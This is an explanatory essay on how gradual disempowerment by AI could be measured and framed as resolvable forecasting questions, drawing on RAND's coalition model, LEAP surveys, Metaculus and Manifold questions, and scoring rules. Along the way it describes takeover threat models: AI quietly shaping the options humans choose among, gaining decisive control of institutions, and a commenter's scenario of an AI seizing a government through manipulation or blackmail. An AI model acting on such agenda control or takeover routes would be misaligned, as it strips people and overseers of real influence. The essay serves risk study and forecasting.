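# Turning gradual AI-driven change into forecasting questions that can be resolved

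## What gradual disempowerment is and what a forecasting question needs

Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over roles that people used to fill. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in a paper that first circulated in January 2025 and then appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Most earlier discussion of catastrophic risk from AI dealt with people who misuse it, such as to make a biological weapon, or with an AI system that pursues its own goals and seizes power abruptly. People could end up with little say over how their societies run without either of these happening, even if AI improved at a steady pace and each system did what its operator wanted.

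A forecasting question is a question about the future with a date and rules for deciding the answer. Groups of forecasters assign probabilities to the possible answers, and anyone can check their accuracy once the date has passed. People worried about gradual disempowerment would like such probabilities because they might give warning while there is still time to act. But the format suits elections and rocket launches, which have little in common with a slow shift in who makes decisions.

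### Why societies have served people, and why they might stop

Economies, cultures and states have served human interests tolerably well, and Kulveit and colleagues think explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice account for only part of this. They attribute the rest to these systems' dependence on people, which has worked as a safeguard although nobody designed it as one. A government needs taxes from people who work, soldiers and officials who carry out its orders, and enough consent that the population does not strike or revolt. A company needs staff and customers. Even an ideology needs living people to pass it on, which limits how much harm it can do to them.

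AI could erode people's influence through decisions that each make sense. A firm replaces some of its staff because AI does the work more cheaply, and its competitors follow or lose business. Wages become a smaller share of the economy, so the state draws more of its revenue from the profits of automated firms. If the state also automates its offices and police, a general strike disrupts it much less than before. Oil states are a rough precedent, since a government funded by resource income has less need to bargain with its taxpayers. Those with economic power can also use it to fund lobbying and media, and the resulting laws and attitudes can speed up the next round of replacement.

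So far, this argument rests on reasoning about incentives, not on measured effects. One objection is that people would still have their votes and property, and that many democracies treat pensioners rather well even though they supply little labour. But those democracies depend on everybody else's labour, so pensioners are weak evidence about how a state would treat people if it needed nobody's labour. People may also keep their legal rights after losing the power to use them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end human civilisation or human control of it, includes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous and keep their formal authority but have lost their effective influence.

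*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, deals with a narrower kind of disempowerment, which it calls "situational". A person who relies on an AI system comes away with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that are not really their own. This happens to individuals, and researchers can look for it in transcripts. The disempowerment that Kulveit and his co-authors describe is more permanent and pervasive. It is a property of whole institutions, and no transcript would show it.

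### What researchers propose to measure

Kulveit and colleagues proposed metrics for the economy, culture and politics. The economic metrics were labour's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount of money those systems spend without supervision, and the division of wealth between industries that rely on AI and industries that rely on people. For culture, they proposed measuring the proportion of widely consumed content that comes mainly from AI, the number and depth of relationships between people and AI systems, and changes in how culture passes from one person to another. The political metrics were the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether humans can still understand the law; the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security services; and how far democratic mechanisms still change outcomes.

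Statistical offices already publish labour's share of income, but not the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. To measure that fraction, someone would first have to define a major decision and settle when an executive who accepts an AI's recommendation counts as having made the decision. A deeper difficulty, which the paper acknowledges, is that researchers lack external reference points for judging whether an economy or a state is serving people. Surveys don't solve this, because people form their opinions inside the culture under examination. If they report being content, that could mean that the system works or that it has led people to want less.

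By October 2026 gradual disempowerment had reached mainstream journalism, with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. The most developed attempt to measure it is Moon and Boudreaux's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), a report from the research organisation RAND. They borrow from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn many preferences into one decision. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome by agreeing, whatever everybody else wants, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

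In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members can carry a decision, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all made up of humans. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten is still all human. If they take a third seat, none is, and one coalition can decide everything without a human vote. The minimal coalition has three members in every case, which is a good reason to track its membership as well as its size.

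The model includes two routes besides replacing members. Humans can drop out of a decision altogether, or AI can control the agenda by shaping which options people see. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the research, Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three and practically invisible. If five humans chose among proposals that an AI system drafted, counting the human decision-makers would not detect the AI's influence. He suggests trends in how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks fall under one system's authority as warning signs.

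Moon and Boudreaux write that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human agency, but also that the erosion is measurable. These claims can both be true because decisive coalitions can be counted in a model, while for a real bank or ministry someone would have to identify them, and no public body does this. Their formal end point, a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice, also needs care because a human dictator would meet that definition as well as an AI system would. Their report clarifies what forecasters would want to know but does not yet give them a number to look up.

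### What makes a question resolvable

To resolve a question is to declare its answer. The resolution criteria are the written rules for doing this, including a named source. The *FAQ* of Metaculus, a well-known forecasting website, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question. A good one would be about the country's score for 2050 in *Freedom in the World*, Freedom House's report on political rights and civil liberties. This question has a date, a source, and a rule that two strangers would apply in the same way, since they only have to look up the score. But a country could break down in ways that Freedom House does not rate, and its score could fall a long way without anything that most people would call a collapse. Much of the dispute over forecasting slow change is about whether a clear resolution justifies replacing the original question with a narrower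 one.

Metaculus likens resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret a question in different but equally reasonable ways, one of them will probably get a bad score undeservedly, and the combined forecast will mix answers to two different questions. Question writers should therefore prefer "before" a date to "by" it, where "before 2010" means before midnight on January 1, 2010, in Coordinated Universal Time.

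Some questions fail anyway, and forecasters get no score on them. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them. One question on the average price of a ransomware kit in 2022 relied on a Microsoft report, but Microsoft left the figure out that year. Another, on when a fusion reactor would reach ignition, failed because researchers define ignition in different ways. A third asked whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023. A clear news report could have settled it as Yes, but settling it as No would have required searching the whole industry. Metaculus voids such questions even when the answer turns out to be Yes, because forecasters would otherwise learn that they only ever resolve as Yes.

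The question "Will AI systems make most major corporate decisions before 2040?" directly addresses the thesis, but Metaculus would have good grounds to reject it. No source publishes the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. The words "major" and "make" are at least as open to dispute as "ignition" was. A dramatic survey might persuade people of a Yes, but it is hard to say what would establish a No.

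### Markets, platforms and scores

Once a question is fit to use, there are two common ways to get a probability from a crowd. One is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out according to how the question resolves. If a contract pays $1 for a Yes and sells for 30 cents, a trader who thinks Yes has a 40% chance expects to gain 10 cents per contract, so they buy. Purchases like this raise the price, and sales by traders who think Yes is less likely lower it, which is why observers read the price as a probability.

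On a forecasting platform, people state their probabilities and the site combines them, with no trading. Metaculus, which stresses that it is not a prediction market, publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Forecasters don't lose money when they are wrong, as traders do, so the platform scores them to encourage accuracy.

A poorly chosen score rewards people for misreporting what they think, which a proper scoring rule avoids. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score is the simplest example. For a yes-or-no question, *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, defines it as the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with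 Yes counted as 1 and No as 0, so a lower score is better.

A forecaster who believes the chance of a Yes is 70% and reports 0.7 will score 0.09 on a Yes (0.3 squared) and 0.49 on a No (0.7 squared). Given her belief, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 0.9 instead, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. Reporting 0.5 also gives 0.25. In general, a forecaster who believes p and reports q expects a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when q equals p.

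Without the squaring, when the penalty is the plain absolute gap, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.42 if she honestly reports 0.7 and only 0.30 if she claims to be certain, so the rule rewards her for overstating her confidence. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that Good Judgment Open scores with the Brier rule and Metaculus with a logarithmic one, both of which are proper. The logarithmic rule is much harsher at the extremes. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

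Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe for the question as written. If the resolution criteria don't capture what people were worried about, forecasters can score well by predicting something else.

### Where slow change and the format part ways

Gradual disempowerment is hard to turn into a forecasting question for three reasons. First, it has no single event to forecast. Moon and Boudreaux see the danger in the fact that no single change appears catastrophic, and Boudreaux says in the RAND interview that there may be no "clear, dramatic moment" at which people lose their agency. A question about when humanity will lose control therefore has no date on which to resolve. Second, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), decreases in human control may be too subtle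 for anyone to detect until people have already ceded their authority. The paper recommends tracking trends over time, with methods like those of long-running studies. Third, according to the same paper, the concept needs a clear formal definition, even when applied only to the military.

There is also no agreed measure of gradual disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale for human agency that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (strong and effective influence). The scale is a shorthand, and any value on it depends on normative judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Two well-informed people could agree on every fact about a country and still rate it 0.4 and 0.8. Formal roles are also a poor guide. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI systems degrades the skills a human overseer needs.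 A company could report year after year that a person signs off on every decision, even as that person becomes less able to judge those decisions.

Long time horizons also make forecasting questions difficult. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, put the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, where doom meant the destruction of much of what humanity values. Few of today's forecasters will live to see that forecast scored. Metaculus warns that good questions are harder to write for more distant dates, and it is disputed whether anyone can forecast accurately that far ahead.

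Question writers have five main ways to deal with this difficulty. First, they can ask for forecasts of a proxy, a measurable quantity such as labour's share of income that stands in for human influence, which nobody can measure directly. A proxy may stop tracking its target once people act on it (Goodhart's law). Second, writers can use a threshold question, about whether an indicator will pass a stated level by a stated date. Third, they can write conditional questions, about one outcome assuming that another has happened, to connect a distant worry to signs that will appear within a few years. Fourth, they can combine many questions into an index, or use the answers to estimate a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that analysts infer from several indicators. Fifth, they can use panel resolution, in which named people or models judge how much influence humans have kept when the date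 comes, but this brings back the opinion that resolution criteria are normally meant to keep out.

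## Forecasting a measured quantity that stands in for the trend

The simplest way to forecast a slow change is to choose a number that somebody already publishes, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI, and ask what it will be in 2030. Anyone can look up the answer, and scoring the forecasts takes only arithmetic, so nobody has to agree on what "losing influence" means. Asking for a number can also reveal that two people who both expect AI to have a "significant" effect on work have different amounts in mind, such as 9% and 30% of hours. Forecasters can also say how sure they are, which a verbal survey seldom captures well.

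### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The main example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first continuous panel survey of AI experts and reports that 339 experts completed at least one of its first three surveys: 119 in AI policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in the AI industry and 68 in economics. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters (generalists with a proven record on short-range questions) and about 1,400 members of the US public.

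Panelists receive five or six questions a month, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years. Each question comes with background, resolution criteria and, where possible, a past value. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

People who agree to do this are not a random sample of those invited. Among the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, compared with 14% of those invited. 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. The institute reweighted the answers to correct for these differences and its main results hardly changed, but reweighting can only correct for recorded traits.

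For most quantities, panelists give three numbers. Someone who enters 9%, 18% and 28% thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the figure will be below 9%, an even chance that it will be below 18%, and a one-in-four chance that it will be above 28%. For the lowest number, the scoring rule penalizes each point of overestimation by 0.75 and each point of underestimation by 0.25. These penalties are reversed for the highest number, and both are 0.5 for the middle number. If the figure turns out to be 12%, the penalties are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 for the lowest number, 0.5 × 6 = 3 for the middle number and 0.25 × 16 = 4 for the highest.

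These rates make the rule proper, meaning that panelists do best by reporting the number they believe. Raising the lowest number by a point adds 0.75 to the penalty if the outcome is below it and subtracts 0.25 if the outcome is above it. These effects balance on average when the chance of an outcome below the number is 25%. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top scorers could weaken this incentive, since an extreme forecast may then be the best way to win.

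The median experts' forecasts for three quantities in the United States were:

| Quantity | Starting value | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 2% or 4.1% (late 2024) | 8% | 18% | not asked |
| Electricity used to train and run AI | 1% (2024) | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| Adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% (July 2025) | 10% | 15% | 30% |

Superforecasters gave similar answers, though slightly lower for electricity (3%, 6% and 10%). The public agreed with the experts on electricity but gave lower figures for work hours (10% in 2030) and for adults with a daily AI companion (20% in 2040). Economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy experts differed little in their forecasts.

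The experts disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. A quarter of them put the central figure for work hours in 2030 at 9% or less, and another quarter at 30% or more. Murphy and colleagues merged all the experts' ranges into one distribution and split its variance into two parts: the average of each person's own variance, and the variance between people's central expectations. For work hours in 2030, individual uncertainty made up 53% of the variance and disagreement 47%. The calculation requires guessing the shape of each person's distribution from only three numbers, so it is least reliable at the extremes. But it can distinguish a panel of confident people who disagree from a panel of unsure people who agree, even if both have the same median.

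Some of LEAP's other questions measure something closer to the replacement of people. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from roughly 0.27% in late 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a late 2025 survey that asked about hiring at the top 15 technology companies. People with no more than a year's experience made up 15% of new hires there in 2019 and 2023, and the median expert expected their share to stay at about 7% through 2040.

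When a forecast is about a published number, mistakes can become clear quickly, as the same survey shows. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute wrote up the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%.

Researchers can also use scores to compare groups of forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that were posed in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants and had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall.

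Because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, it can distinguish forecasters changing their minds from changes in who is on the panel. The first question it repeated was about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The institute considers this question inherently subjective, and nobody will ever resolve it. LEAP also includes a question about scenarios of AI progress, which the panel will resolve by a later vote.

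### Why the starting value is both 2% and 4.1%

The two starting values for AI-assisted work hours come from different drafts of the same study. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and elsewhere surveyed US workers about their own use of generative AI and estimated a range for the share of all work hours it assisted. The institute calculated a midpoint of 2.0% for September 2024 from an early draft, and panelists saw that figure. A later draft had a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, so Murphy and colleagues used its midpoint of 4.1%, dated November 2024, when they reported the results. The question's background gave the starting value of 2.0% but also cited an intermediate draft from June 2025, whose range of 1.3% to 5.4% has a midpoint of 3.35%.

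The revised starting value changes what the forecasts seem to mean. An 18% share in 2030 is nine times the original value but little more than four times the revised one. For the end of 2025, the median expert predicted 4%, which was double the figure panelists were shown but slightly below the revised figure for a year earlier. If panelists were thinking in multiples, the revised value would have led them to forecast about 37% for 2030, but they might still have chosen 18% if they were thinking about which jobs could use AI at all.

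Even the revised estimate is rough. The top of its range is about four times the bottom, a spread nearly as large as the growth the median expert expects by 2030.

The resolution criteria for this question have a good rule for ranges, which is to take the average. The institute will use a future edition of the St. Louis study or, failing that, a comparable national survey. If there is neither, panelists will estimate the current value (a nowcast). But the criteria have no rule for choosing between drafts, which caused the trouble. The original team is still publishing. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a nationally representative survey to measure how workers use the technology. The institute will have to decide which of the team's papers count as editions of the same study.

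The other two quantities also depend on their sources. No official body reports AI's share of US electricity, so the institute estimated the 1% itself. Its question covers all the electricity that specialised AI servers use, whatever they are running, because it is hard to establish what each server is used for. The 6% for AI companions comes from a poll that let respondents decide what companionship meant. To resolve the question, the institute will also accept polls that ask about emotional support or social interaction, and this broader wording could raise the figure even if behaviour doesn't change. The question does have a strong fallback, since the institute will run its own survey of at least 1,000 adults if no suitable poll appears in the 12 months before the date.

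A percentage can also mislead because of its denominator. Several panelists pointed out that electric cars will raise total electricity use, which would hold down AI's share even as its consumption grew. The AI-assisted share of work hours can even fall because AI is doing more. Suppose ten people work 40 hours a week each, and AI assists with 40 of the 400 hours, or 10%. If AI then takes over the jobs of two people who accounted for 30 of those assisted hours, 320 hours of human work remain, and AI assists with 10 of them, or about 3%. One panelist asked whether a brief that used to take five hours and now takes 30 minutes with AI should count as five assisted hours or half an hour.

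LEAP had to drop one question, about the percentage of weekly teaching hours that American schoolchildren would spend using AI tutoring or teaching tools. The question had been extensively vetted, but panelists still interpreted it in opposing ways, so the institute left their answers out of its analysis.

### Thirty metrics over a century

Metaculus applied the same approach to a much longer period. In 2022 it launched a tournament on 30 metrics from Our World in Data, a website that collects statistics on long-run change, and asked for their values in 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Anyone on the platform could take part, and the average question attracted 19 people. Nearly 20 of the platform's most accurate forecasters also worked separately on 20 of the metrics.

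The metrics ranged from nuclear warheads to chickens slaughtered for meat. The closest to gradual disempowerment were the number of people living in liberal democracies and trust in government across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. None measured who or what makes decisions, partly because the organisers looked for global series with recent data and a single trend line that would make sense over every period from one year to a hundred. These criteria all but ruled out any shift that nobody had begun to measure, even an important one.

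Metaculus offered $8,000 for accurate forecasts of the 2023 values and the same for 2025. For the later years, it offered $4,000 for good comments instead of accurate forecasts. A forecast for 2122 can still show what people expect and why, but it loses most of the advantage of being easy to check.

The rules for resolving these questions are more useful as a model. The question of how many people live in liberal democracies (1.05 billion in 2021) resolves to the first credible figure that Our World in Data reports for the given year. Later revisions don't change the answer, although Metaculus may resolve the question again if the figure contained a significant error. If Our World in Data stops reporting the series, Metaculus may use another credible source or resolve the question as Ambiguous.

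Resolving a question by the first published figure makes the answer final on a definite day. But first estimates are often the least accurate, so forecasters are partly predicting what statisticians will initially believe. This matters most over short periods, when the quantity itself has had little time to change. One of the platform's top forecasters wrote that, for nuclear warheads in the short term, "the biggest sources of uncertainty are changes in measurement".

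All the questions except those on population and GDP also resolve as Ambiguous if humanity goes extinct or no longer has a developed society. The forecast for liberal democracies in 2122 therefore applies only to worlds in which civilisation has survived. The population question does count a collapse, and forecasters put the chance of there being fewer than 500 million people by 2122 at 16%. If gradual disempowerment could end in collapse, a metric whose rules exclude collapse leaves out part of the risk.

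### Making "the share of decisions made by algorithms" resolvable

Decisions seem closer to human influence than electricity or work hours are, but they don't work as the basis for a forecasting question because there is no natural way to count them. A share trade, a bank loan and a prison sentence would each count as one decision.

In a hypothetical country, algorithms make 95% of 1 billion share trades a year and half of 10 million loan decisions, while human judges decide all 100,000 criminal sentences. Algorithms therefore make 955 million of the 1,010.1 million decisions, or 94.545%. If the country handed all its sentencing to algorithms, that percentage would rise to 94.555%. The change would transform the justice system but raise the figure by only a hundredth of a percentage point, and a quiet year on the stock exchange could easily lower it by more.

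Weighting does not solve this. If the three categories count equally, the original share is about 48%, but splitting loans into mortgages and credit cards would change that figure again. Weighting by money would leave out sentencing, where the stakes are not financial. Any set of weights is a judgment about which decisions matter, and forecasters would have to guess that judgment as well as the facts.

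Ride-hailing works better because its denominator counts only one kind of thing, trips. The phrase can be made measurable in the same way, by choosing one agency and one type of decision. In this example, an imaginary agency decides disability benefit claims and publishes an annual statistical report that separates decisions by how it processed them.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Question | What percentage of the agency's first decisions on disability benefit claims in 2030 will have had no employee review? |
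| Denominator | All approvals and refusals of new claims that the agency issues from January 1 to December 31, 2030. Renewals, appeals and withdrawn claims do not count. |
| Numerator | The decisions in the denominator for which no employee opened the case file between the claim's arrival and the decision. |
| Source | The agency's annual statistical report for 2030. If it gives only the two counts, divide them and round to one decimal place. |
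| Dates | Forecasting closes at the end of December 31, 2029, Coordinated Universal Time. The report must appear before January 1, 2032. |
| Revisions | The first published figure counts. The only exception is a correction of a clerical error that the agency issues within 30 days. |
| Changed definitions | If the agency redefines "new claim" or "review", use its figure on the old definition. If it does not publish one, go to the fallback. |
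| Fallback | Use the same counts from the national audit office or, failing that, from the agency's reply to a public records request before July 1, 2032. Otherwise annul the question. |

Excluding some decisions from the denominator can affect the answer more than anything AI does. If the agency decides 400,000 new claims, 100,000 of them without review, the answer is 25%. If it also renews 600,000 existing awards automatically, including the renewals would raise the answer to 70%, although most of those decisions may only confirm what an official decided years ago.

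The numerator depends on whether an employee opened the file, which a computer system can record. If it counted decisions "made by an algorithm" instead, people would disagree about whether to include cases where an official accepts a recommendation, and about whether an old eligibility formula is an algorithm. Whether someone opened the file is a cruder test, but two people with the same records would get the same count. An employee who opens a file for five seconds still counts as having reviewed it, so the figure could understate how much the agency relies on its software. There is a separate dispute about how well such figures measure human influence.

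The rule for revisions states in advance how to treat revised figures, which LEAP had to explain afterwards. If the agency first reports 25% and revises this to 31% a year later, the answer remains 25%. The rule for changed definitions covers the case where the series keeps its name but no longer counts the same thing.

The fallback needs to list two further sources to try before the question is annulled, because an agency might stop publishing for a reason connected to the answer. Suppose forecasters think the share is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. They are sure the agency would publish the lower figure but see a 50% chance that it would suppress the higher one. Their expected share is 50%. If the question counts only when the agency publishes, the expected share falls to (0.5 × 20 + 0.25 × 80) ÷ 0.75 = 40%, which looks more reassuring only because the agency might hide bad news. Falling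 back on an audit office with independent access to the records reduces this bias.

The finished question covers only one benefit, so a government could automate its police or courts without changing the answer. Covering police and courts would take more questions, each with its own denominator.

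## Asking whether an indicator will cross a threshold

The share of benefit claims that an agency decides without human review could rise by two points a year for twenty years without an event that prompts anyone to react. A threshold question asks people to forecast, for example, whether the share will pass 25% before 2030. If it does, there is a definite event to report and react to. "Above 25%" is also easier to explain to a minister than a probability distribution.

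A threshold that everyone knows in advance also lets people agree on a response before it is crossed. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a US policy framework in which the response depends mainly on the unemployment rate. At about 5% unemployment, the government would prepare, for instance by giving more Americans investment accounts. At about 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance, and Anthropic would support rules that manage how fast firms displace workers. If unemployment rose above historical peaks, the government would have to find new taxes and new ways of sharing income. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically once disruption from AI exceeds defined thresholds. An AI company can more readily promise to accept limits at 10% unemployment while the rate is near 5%, and because the rate is public, others can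 hold the company to that promise.

Anthropic chose unemployment because it is widely understood and regularly measured. But it points out that workers may keep their jobs while their pay, security and conditions get worse, and a trigger based on unemployment would miss that. Triggers can also fire late. The Extended Benefits programme, which dates from 1970, lengthens unemployment insurance in states with high unemployment, but it takes effect so late and unevenly that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions.

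Ideally, a threshold would mark a real change in the world. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to look for tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", past which institutions could no longer rebuild lost human expertise by normal means because doing so would cost too much when AI systems already do the work. Its position would depend on how fast AI improves, how much institutions have delegated, and where they have lost capacity. Nobody has located such a point, and it may keep moving. For now, question writers choose the percentages in threshold questions by judgment, and an indicator that stays just below one is not evidence of safety.

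### The administrative disempowerment question

The closest existing example is *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* on Manifold, where people trade with play money. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote the question for a study of which near-term events would most change people's estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the question began with an expert who imagined a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of control over their own lives in some administrative domain, for example through a blacklist, and the response is inadequate. The question's writers turned this scenario into five triggers, any one of which resolves the question Yes.

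| Trigger | Level | Duration | Reference value in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen assets | At least 1% of a country's people lose access to all or a non-trivial part of their financial assets, or domestic entities lose access to assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP | A year or more | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020; Chinese banks froze over $5 billion for at least nine months in 2022 |
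| Voting | At least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy cannot vote or have their votes thrown out | One national election | About 2.5% of the US voting-age population cannot vote because of a felony conviction |
| Movement | More than 3% of residents face travel bans or lose documents such as passports | At least 3 months | 81,000 people were on the US No Fly List in 2016 |
| Internet access | More than 10% of the population lose access to the internet or to lawful parts of it | At least 3 months | None |
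| Housing or employment | More than 5% of citizens face legal restrictions on certain homes or jobs | At least 1 year | About 0.2% of the US population is on a sex offender registry |

The reference values help forecasters judge how far each trigger is from present practice, which varies widely. The No Fly List would have to grow from 81,000 people to about 9.7 million, 120 times as many, to reach 3% of the US population. The Chinese freeze would have to be about 18 times as large to reach 0.5% of China's GDP. Disenfranchisement in the United States would only have to double. The British figure already exceeds the threshold in one sense, since 800,000 accounts is equivalent to about 1.2% of the UK population. But one person can hold several accounts, some accounts belong to businesses, and a freeze counts only if it lasts a year.

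All these figures cover restrictions regardless of who or what imposed them. A country could therefore meet a trigger without restricting anybody new, if it handed the administration of existing restrictions to AI. Whether that counts depends on what it means for AI systems to be "responsible", the word used in four of the five triggers. Suppose a legislature takes the vote away from people with certain convictions, and officials use an AI program to match the electoral roll against court records. The program removes 5% of voters. AI could be considered responsible because it picked out each name, or the legislature could, because the same people would have lost their votes if clerks had done the matching. If half of the matches were wrong, the legislature would be responsible for some of the removals and the program for the rest, and the program's share might fall below 5% of voters.

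The question also has no rule for cases where an employee approves what the software proposes, such as an account freeze recommended by a bank's fraud model. It relies on reports from "credible sources", and a journalist who writes that "AI froze the accounts" may not have considered whether an employee approved the freeze.

Other wording could let the question resolve Yes on events that few people would recognise as a Yes. "Legally restricting" access to housing could mean restricting it by law or merely in a lawful way. On the second reading, landlords' screening software might qualify if it kept 5% of citizens out of a certain type of flat for a year. The internet trigger covers "parts or functions" of the internet, so an automated age check that blocked children from one feature of a popular website might affect 10% of the population. The deadline is "before 2030" in the title but "by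 2030" in the rules.

The wording also changed between the study and Manifold's public version. In the study, the assets trigger covered only AI systems that somebody within the country had deployed or contracted. Manifold's version omits this condition, so an attack by a foreign AI system could count there but not in the study. The writers had earlier dropped another part of the expert's idea, an inadequate response, from all five triggers. The durations partly make up for this, because if a mistaken travel ban lasts three months, nobody corrected it promptly.

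A commenter on Manifold complained that the criteria seemed far from what most people would understand by "administrative disempowerment", which sounded more like an AI taking over a national government through manipulation, blackmail, wealth or deadly force. The title does suggest that, but the criteria are quite close to the expert's blacklist, so a trader who read only the title would be forecasting a different event. According to *Mantic Monday*, a column on forecasting, prediction markets now have a rude nickname for people who foresee what will happen but lose their bet on a technicality in the rules.

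Neither the commenter's meaning nor the expert's covers a gradual loss of influence very well. A government could let AI decide every tax assessment and benefit claim without restricting enough people to set off a trigger. But the question could resolve Yes if a president used AI to strike opponents from the electoral roll, even though power would have passed to another person, not to AI.

### Forecasts from 8% to 37%

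In January 2025, 16 forecasters on Metaculus had a combined forecast of 7.9%, with a range of 3% to 23%. Manifold's price was 34% in December 2025, but the market had only five traders and 65 units of play money. Manifold had shown the same figures in March, so the price may only reflect what a few people thought before then.

In the study, eight superforecasters gave an average of 16% in July 2023. One answered 0.5%, and the other seven averaged 18%. Five experts who were concerned about AI risk gave an average of 37%, though one of them answered 5%.

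The two figures don't show that superforecasters thought the event twice as likely as Metaculus users did, because Metaculus reports a median and the study reports a mean. A few high answers raise a mean much more than a median. The Metaculus range extends from 3% to 23% around a median of 7.9%, so the mean there was probably higher than 8%. The forecasts were also made on different dates, with less time left before 2030 for the later ones, and people may have disagreed about what "responsible" means as much as about what AI will do. The groups are too small to separate these explanations.

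### What a yes or no leaves out

Medical statisticians have argued for years about turning measurements into categories. Tustumi (2022), in *Choosing the most appropriate cut-point for continuous variables*, argues that a cut-off makes decisions easier, such as whether a patient's body mass index calls for surgery. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* accepts that decisions require categories but warns that analysis does not, and that splitting a measurement into two categories loses more information than splitting it into several.

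*A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* calculates how much information is lost by reducing a test result to whether it crosses a cut-off. In its example, a fifth of patients have a disease, and their test results average one standard deviation higher than those of healthy patients. The best single cut-off correctly identifies 63% of the sick and 75% of the healthy. It yields 0.071 bits of information on average, where one bit is the information from a fair coin toss. Using each patient's exact result would yield about 0.106 bits, so even the best cut-off discards a third of the available information, and a badly placed one discards more.

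Suppose a forecast of the share of a benefit agency's decisions that will go unreviewed in 2030 follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 5 points. A threshold of 25% is one standard deviation above the mean, so the chance of passing it is 16%. The chance of passing 30%, two standard deviations above the mean, is 2%. If new evidence raises the mean to 22%, these chances rise to 27% and 5%.

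A newspaper could truthfully report that the risk of passing 30% had more than doubled, although the expected share had moved by only two points. With a threshold of 50%, the same evidence would not visibly change the forecast, since the chance would be practically zero before and after. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. employment to population ratio fall below 30% before 2030?* (2024) sets a similarly distant threshold. The ratio has lately been about 60%, so employment would have to fall by roughly half. In September 2025, 32 forecasters put the chance at 1%. That is reassuring about a collapse, but jobs could disappear steadily for years before the forecast moved much.

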